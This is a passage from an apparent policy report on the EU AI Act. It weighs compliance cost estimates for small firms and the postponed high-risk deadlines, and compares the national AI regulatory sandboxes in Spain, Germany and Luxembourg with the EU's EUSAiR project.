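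That is a good answer for medical devices but a weaker one for recruitment software, which no product safety law covers. Renda and colleagues themselves warned that firms in lightly regulated industries might face a one-off cost large enough to be a barrier to entry. If the recruitment firm has to start from nothing, set-up alone would cost it 3.2% to 5.5% of a year's turnover.

#### The €600,000

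For the higher figure, the signatories cited Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 staff. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their managers' time. Legal technology firms reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. These are companies' own expectations from a small sample, gathered before the technical standards were finished. Kilian has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that tests AI systems.

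The €600,000 looks like the sum of the €319,000, a year of compliance staff and the medical technology company's €200,000 for certification. If so, it combines costs that few firms would face together. A medical technology company that may well pay €200,000 for certification usually has a quality management system already. The recruitment firm may need a new system, but it pays nothing for certification.

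DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) reports on interviews with nine start-ups and SMEs about the draft law. All expected extra costs, but they found it hard to estimate how much. They thought the biggest burden on small firms would be time taken away from developing products. Simpler paperwork should reduce the time lost, but none of the Act's support measures replaces it.

### How many small firms would pay

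Even if the high estimates are right, they apply to a minority of firms. In January 2025, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems fall outside the Act's main obligations. That does not necessarily mean most SMEs are unaffected, but the Commission did make that claim in its 2021 impact assessment, as Ireland's Department of Enterprise noted in its own test.

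CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, while the Commission expected 5–15%. Kilian and colleagues cited an assumption that 10–20% of the EU's AI companies develop or distribute such systems. Most SMEs are not AI companies, so the share of all SMEs that do so must be much smaller.

The Irish test is less reassuring about the firms that do come under the high-risk rules. It repeats the Commission's finding that they would bear costs similar to those of large companies. The same cost is a greater burden for a firm with a turnover of €6 million than for one with €600 million. Yet on the test's checklist, the Department answered "no" when asked whether the effects on SMEs were likely to be more substantial than on other companies, and "no" when asked whether the changes would create compliance costs. The second answer is hard to reconcile with the Department's own text.

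The industry's figures and the Commission's reply are therefore compatible. Few small firms develop high-risk systems, but those that do may face a serious cost. An average across all SMEs would obscure that cost, while the joint statement's maximum figures are too high for most of the firms affected.

### Delay or support

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

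Small firms needed the extra time. Most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed considered the original deadline impractical. They estimated that a single technical standard takes about 12 months to implement, while the expected publication dates left them six to eight months to implement about 35. The national authorities were not ready either. Before the postponement, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* reported that only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that would supervise the market and advise firms.

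The delay is worth more to the recruitment firm than most of the support. Based on the study's estimate, not having to maintain a quality management system for sixteen months saves the firm about €95,000. The fee reduction saves it nothing, the documentation form saves perhaps €2,000, and the cap on fines matters only if the firm breaks the law.

The delay may help the firm even more because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. If the firm begins selling its software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting those duties. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A software company may not benefit for long, since it can hardly leave its product's design unchanged for years. The exemption also gives firms a reason to put off improvements,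 and job applicants go without the Act's protections in the meantime.

A firm that launches its first product in 2029 gains nothing from the delay, and the simplified quality management system is the only support measure that could save it a large sum. If the system cut the costs estimated in the study by a quarter, the firm would save roughly €48,000 to €83,000 at the start and €18,000 a year afterwards. The actual saving depends on what the Commission's guidelines allow firms to simplify.

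## The first national sandboxes

Spain was the only one of the EU's 27 member states with an operational AI sandbox by May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Its pilot closed the following month. The other governments have until August 2027 to set one up, so they have mostly published plans.

### Open, announced and missing

The most detailed count comes from Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), she sorted the member states by what they had made public by June 2025.

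| Stage in June 2025 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | Spain |
| Actively preparing | 5 | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intentions announced | 4 | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plan | 16 | All other member states except Greece, including Germany, France, Italy and Denmark |

The numbers add up to 26 because Greece is missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service was still using this count in April 2026. If The Regulatory Review was right in May 2026, none of the five countries that were actively preparing a sandbox had opened one by then. Finland, one of the five, had expected its rules to be in force by 1 February 2026.

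Counts also depend on what qualifies as an AI sandbox. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark as having operational sandboxes, while Ahern listed it among the countries without a detailed plan. Denmark's data protection authority already ran a sandbox for AI projects that raise privacy questions, but its scope is narrower than the AI Act requires.

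Spain, Germany and Luxembourg show three different stages.

| | Spain | Germany | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | State secretariat for digitalisation and AI, with the AI supervisor AESIA | Federal Network Agency | Data protection authority (CNPD); other authorities may open their own |
| Legal basis | Royal Decree 817/2023 | AI implementation act (KI-MIG), June 2026 | Bill 8476 |
| Opening date | April 2025; closed June 2026 | Simulation from May 2025 | None known |
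| Places | 12 AI systems | Two test cases | None announced |
| Rule for SMEs | Up to 25 of 100 points for type of applicant | Priority for SMEs and start-ups | Priority under the EU Act |
| Cost to an SME | Free | Free under the EU Act | Free under the EU Act |
| Guidance | Training, expert advice and 16 public guides | Paper on medical AI; planned contact point | Planned |
| Results | 11 systems finished | Report with lessons for authorities | None known |

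### Spain

Spain presented its pilot with the European Commission in June 2022, but the first firms didn't start until April 2025. Some of the delay is understandable, since the EU only adopted the AI Act in 2024. The state secretariat for digitalisation and AI ran the pilot, and the data protection and medicines agencies took part.

Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation set out the selection rules in its January 2025 slides, *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas*. It scored applications out of 100. Social or business impact was worth up to 30 points, innovation or technical complexity 20, and the quality of the technical report 10. Explainability, maturity and respect for Spain's charter of digital rights were worth five each. The remaining 25 points depended on the type of organisations involved, such as SMEs, start-ups, and the users and partners they brought with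 them.

The AI Act leaves open what priority for SMEs means in practice, and this is one answer. Being small earned points, but a project also needed at least half the marks for innovation, for impact and overall. Each application also had to include one to five SMEs or start-ups, so a large company could apply if it had a small partner.

The ministry accepted 12 of 44 applications and named the winners in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). They included a credit-scoring tool, facial recognition for crowds, an age check for vending machines, software that monitors patients by telephone, and an Airbus Operations assistant that answers workers' questions about operating instructions.

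The ministry spread the places across sectors to cover as many kinds of high-risk AI as possible, and two went to employment. One was for the applicant-ranking system of InfoJobs, a job board, which is very close to what the 40-person recruitment firm in the earlier examples is building. The other was for a service that matches freelancers with projects. A small recruitment firm would have been competing against a well-known job board for one of two places.

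Participation was free but took a lot of work. The ministry planned for the process to last 12 to 13 months, starting with training and a diagnosis of where each system fell short. Each firm then committed to an adaptation plan with weekly targets and carried it out with advice from independent experts. After that, the firm assessed its own compliance, went through a simulated conformity assessment and drew up a plan for monitoring the product after sale.

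The pilot closed on 12 June 2026 with 11 of the 12 systems finished, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The ministry did not explain what happened to the twelfth, though firms were free to withdraw.

#### How many small firms took part

The ministry has given two versions of the SME figures. In April 2025 it said that up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups would take part in the sandbox. In June 2026 it gave the same numbers for the firms behind the 44 applications. The earlier version is more plausible. Every application had to include at least one small firm, so if only 24 firms were behind the 44 applications, many would have applied more than once. Under the earlier version, 24 firms would take part in the 12 selected projects, an average of two per project.

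Even so, that doesn't show how many of the 24 were providers with their own product in the sandbox and how many were partners in someone else's. The ministry did not break down the 11 finished systems by firm size in its closing statement. It also did not say what firms spent, how much time they saved or whether any product had since passed a conformity assessment. The call for applications promised a report on the results, which would be the obvious place for this information.

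#### The guides

Far more firms can use the pilot's written guidance than could enter the pilot. AESIA (2025) announced guides based on the sandbox in December, and its website now has 16. They explain the requirements for high-risk systems and come in modules with different levels of detail, so a small firm doesn't have to read everything. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) made clear that the guides are not binding, so they don't give firms the certainty that the Munich chamber wanted from official answers. They are still useful while the official technical standards are unfinished.

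The pilot cost about €4.3 million, funded by Spain's recovery plan, according to the Spanish version of the closing statement, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is roughly €360,000 for each system admitted, more than the €319,000 that the joint industry statement of March 2026 gave as an SME's initial compliance cost. The comparison is a little unfair because the pilot's results also fed into the guides, but it suggests that intensive supervision is too expensive to offer to every small firm that might want it.

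AESIA plans new calls under an AI bill that Spain's government approved on 26 May 2026. The bill would let other supervisory authorities open sandboxes in their own sectors. The Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) still listed it as a bill in August, so the next round had no firm date.

### Germany

By spring 2026, Germany had simulated a sandbox but not opened one. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, began the simulation in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. According to the agency's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page, the simulation followed two medical AI cases. This work led to a paper on what the high-risk rules require of AI-based medical devices. Hesse's Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026) published the final report in March.

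The exercise was meant to teach the authorities how to run a sandbox. Two medical cases are little guide to what a recruitment or machinery firm would need, and they provide no evidence on whether small firms would be admitted.

#### What the German law provides

The legal basis is the KI-MIG, Germany's law for applying the AI Act. The first draft dates from 12 September 2025, according to the law firm Heuking's *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026). Under section 13, the Federal Network Agency must set up at least one sandbox and give SMEs and start-ups priority, according to *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), comments on the draft by the AI industry association KI Bundesverband. The draft set a deadline of 2 August 2026, which was still the EU's deadline at the time.

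The association also welcomed that the draft keeps the rule treating real-world tests as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The AI Act would have let Germany exclude this kind of approval.

The cabinet approved the bill on 10 February 2026. The association told its members in *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) that the bill provides for a coordination and competence centre, KoKIVO, at the agency and for advice aimed at start-ups and SMEs. BaFin, the financial regulator, remains responsible for AI in finance, and 16 state authorities remain responsible for areas such as education and social services.

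#### DIHK's verdict

DIHK supported the aims of the draft but warned that scattered responsibilities, missing contact points and unclear procedures could hold back innovation. It wanted the Federal Network Agency to be the main supervisor and to promote innovation. It also asked for sandboxes that were practical and accessible online, preferably with the involvement of regional bodies such as the chambers, which are DIHK's members. It had also asked for a role for its members in 2021, when it requested help for small firms.

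DIHK also asked for guidelines on fines for SMEs, with an emphasis on prevention, and for a realistic estimate of what the law would cost companies. It was concerned that financial firms would have to pay for BaFin's supervision of AI. A review of the supervisory structure is planned for three years after the law takes effect, and DIHK wanted business involved in it early.

The government kept the distributed structure and relied on KoKIVO to coordinate it. This partly answers the complaint about contact points, but it can't be credited to DIHK, because KoKIVO was already in the draft DIHK commented on. The authorities also remain separate, so a firm selling to schools in several states may get one explanation from KoKIVO and still have to deal with several supervisors.

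The Bundestag, the German parliament, was due to vote on the law on 11 June 2026. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association welcomed the law because it settled who was responsible for what. A Bundestag committee had amended the bill and drafted a resolution asking the government to check regularly how efficient, effective and practical the agency's advice is. The Bundestag adopted the resolution along with the law. The resolution is in line with what DIHK wanted but sets no targets, such as a maximum time for answering a small firm's question.

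### Luxembourg

Luxembourg was one of the first member states to propose a national law for applying the AI Act. Bill 8476, which the government sent to the chambers for comment in December 2024, would make the data protection authority (CNPD) the default supervisor and have it host a sandbox. Seven other authorities would supervise AI in their own fields, and any competent authority could open its own sandbox.

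Luxembourg's two business chambers, the Chambre de Commerce and the Chambre des Métiers (for skilled trades), issued a joint opinion on the bill, the *Avis commun* (2025), on 2 April. They approved the bill on condition that the government took their comments into account. They wanted Luxembourg to become a "testing hub" with better conditions than the EU requires, partly to attract firms from outside the EU.

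Their conditions for a good sandbox were fairly specific:

- low-cost participation
- close help from the CNPD in drafting the sandbox plan
- short tests that keep pace with a product's launch schedule
- strong protection for business models and algorithms
- multilingual specialists with practical experience
- an exit report that feeds directly into the conformity assessment
- clear national rules on liability for harm during tests

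Some of these factors are outside Luxembourg's control. The AI Act already makes participation free for SMEs, so low fees would mainly help larger companies. EU law also limits how much weight an exit report can carry. The government has more influence over the quality of the sandbox's staff and how much time they have for each firm.

The chambers found the budget weak. The CNPD expected to need eight extra staff in 2025 and three more in 2026. It had set aside only €2,475 for training in the first year, or about €310 for each of that year's recruits, and had no budget for telling firms about the sandbox. Only three of the ten authorities with new tasks had estimated their needs.

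The chambers also worried about overlapping supervisors. They said a bank's recruitment software, for example, could come under both the financial regulator and the CNPD unless the bill limited the sector regulators to their core business. They asked for common procedures, joint working groups and, if possible, one authority instead of three to approve notified bodies. They wanted warnings to come before fines where possible.

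It is unclear whether the government accepted any of these requests, and there are no known figures on firms admitted to an AI Act sandbox in Luxembourg. The "testing hub" would be of limited use to many of the chambers' members. For example, a joinery firm that buys its AI from a supplier can't apply to a sandbox by itself, so it would benefit more from having the CNPD answer its questions.

### EUSAiR

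The EU funds EUSAiR (EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI), a two-year project to help countries prepare. The project works with the Commission's AI Office on common frameworks and on training for authorities, and aims to make sandboxes cheaper and easier for small firms to enter.

Its pilots let firms test their compliance with the AI Act in real or simulated settings, with expert advice. They were planned to run from October 2025 to June 2026, with room for up to 90 use cases, more than seven times as many as Spain's pilot. Firms of any size could apply at any time. There are no known figures on how many firms took part or how many of them were SMEs.

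The project also supported CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from September. Its contributors thought help with compliance was particularly valuable for smaller organisations without their own regulatory experts. They argued that participants need one clear path through the sandbox, with a single authority in charge and others joining only when their expertise is needed.

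That is close to what DIHK and the Luxembourg chambers asked for. However, the note draws on a workshop and written contributions, mostly from academics, lawyers and officials, and not on a survey of SMEs, so this is not a finding about what small firms need.

### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern expected three problems with national sandboxes. Authorities might lack the capacity to run them, countries and regulators might fail to coordinate, and firms might not find them attractive enough to join. The evidence so far most clearly supports the concern about capacity.

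#### Capacity

A sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and Ahern argued that firms would lose trust in one whose staff didn't understand the technology. Experience with earlier sandboxes seems to help. Ahern counted ten countries that had opened an AI sandbox, were preparing one or had announced plans for one, and all but Croatia and Finland had already run sandboxes for financial technology.

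Spain supervised 12 systems with €4.3 million and outside experts. In Germany, the bill sent to the Bundestag estimated the Federal Network Agency's costs at about €6.2 million a year, including overheads, for all its new tasks under the law, including the sandbox. If supervision cost as much per system in Germany as in Spain, a sandbox with 12 places would use more than two-thirds of one year's funding. Luxembourg's training budget suggests the same problem on a smaller scale.

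Ahern also cited a World Bank finding that sandboxes give intensive help to a few firms, while advice centres can help many more. A well-staffed help desk may therefore be a better use of public money for most SMEs than a few more sandbox places.

#### Coordination

Coordinating several regulators is already a problem within countries. Spain brought the privacy and medicines regulators into its pilot from the start, which was easier because one body was in charge. Germany and Luxembourg spread supervision over many authorities and then added a central contact point. Ahern thought a single contact point like Luxembourg's could make a sandbox more attractive, but neither country has yet shown that this arrangement works with real applicants.

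The German simulation may have been useful mainly for showing where different laws overlap or conflict. A contributor to the CybeRights note saw this as the main value of a national pilot run by telecoms, data protection and innovation authorities, a description that fits the German simulation.

Ahern feared that firms would pick the most lenient country's sandbox, but this can hardly be tested while there is only one. Spain's pilot also required applicants to be established in Spain or to have ties to a firm there. The Luxembourg chambers wanted to run sandboxes jointly with neighbouring states, and the Austrian and Munich chambers also wanted cross-border sandboxes. In mid-2025 Ahern found no sign that any country was planning one.

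#### Attractiveness

Ahern gave several reasons why firms might avoid sandboxes. A sandbox doesn't relax the rules or certify the product, and it requires firms to show regulators their trade secrets and weaknesses. Large companies might prefer to pay for legal advice and follow the technical standards, which will carry a presumption of compliance once they are ready. Small firms have fewer alternatives because the standards are hard to apply without expert help.

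Spain's 44 applications for 12 places suggest that firms want sandboxes. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so firms had little to gain from protection from fines, but they still wanted the advice. Airbus also joined, which suggests that large companies may be more interested than Ahern expected. However, the Spanish pilot offered training, outside experts and a mock assessment, none of which the AI Act guarantees, and a sandbox without them might attract fewer firms.

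Evidence from finance is more encouraging but hard to apply to AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that firms that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some of them would probably have attracted more investment anyway. The regulator also grants the authorisation itself, which an AI sandbox can't do.
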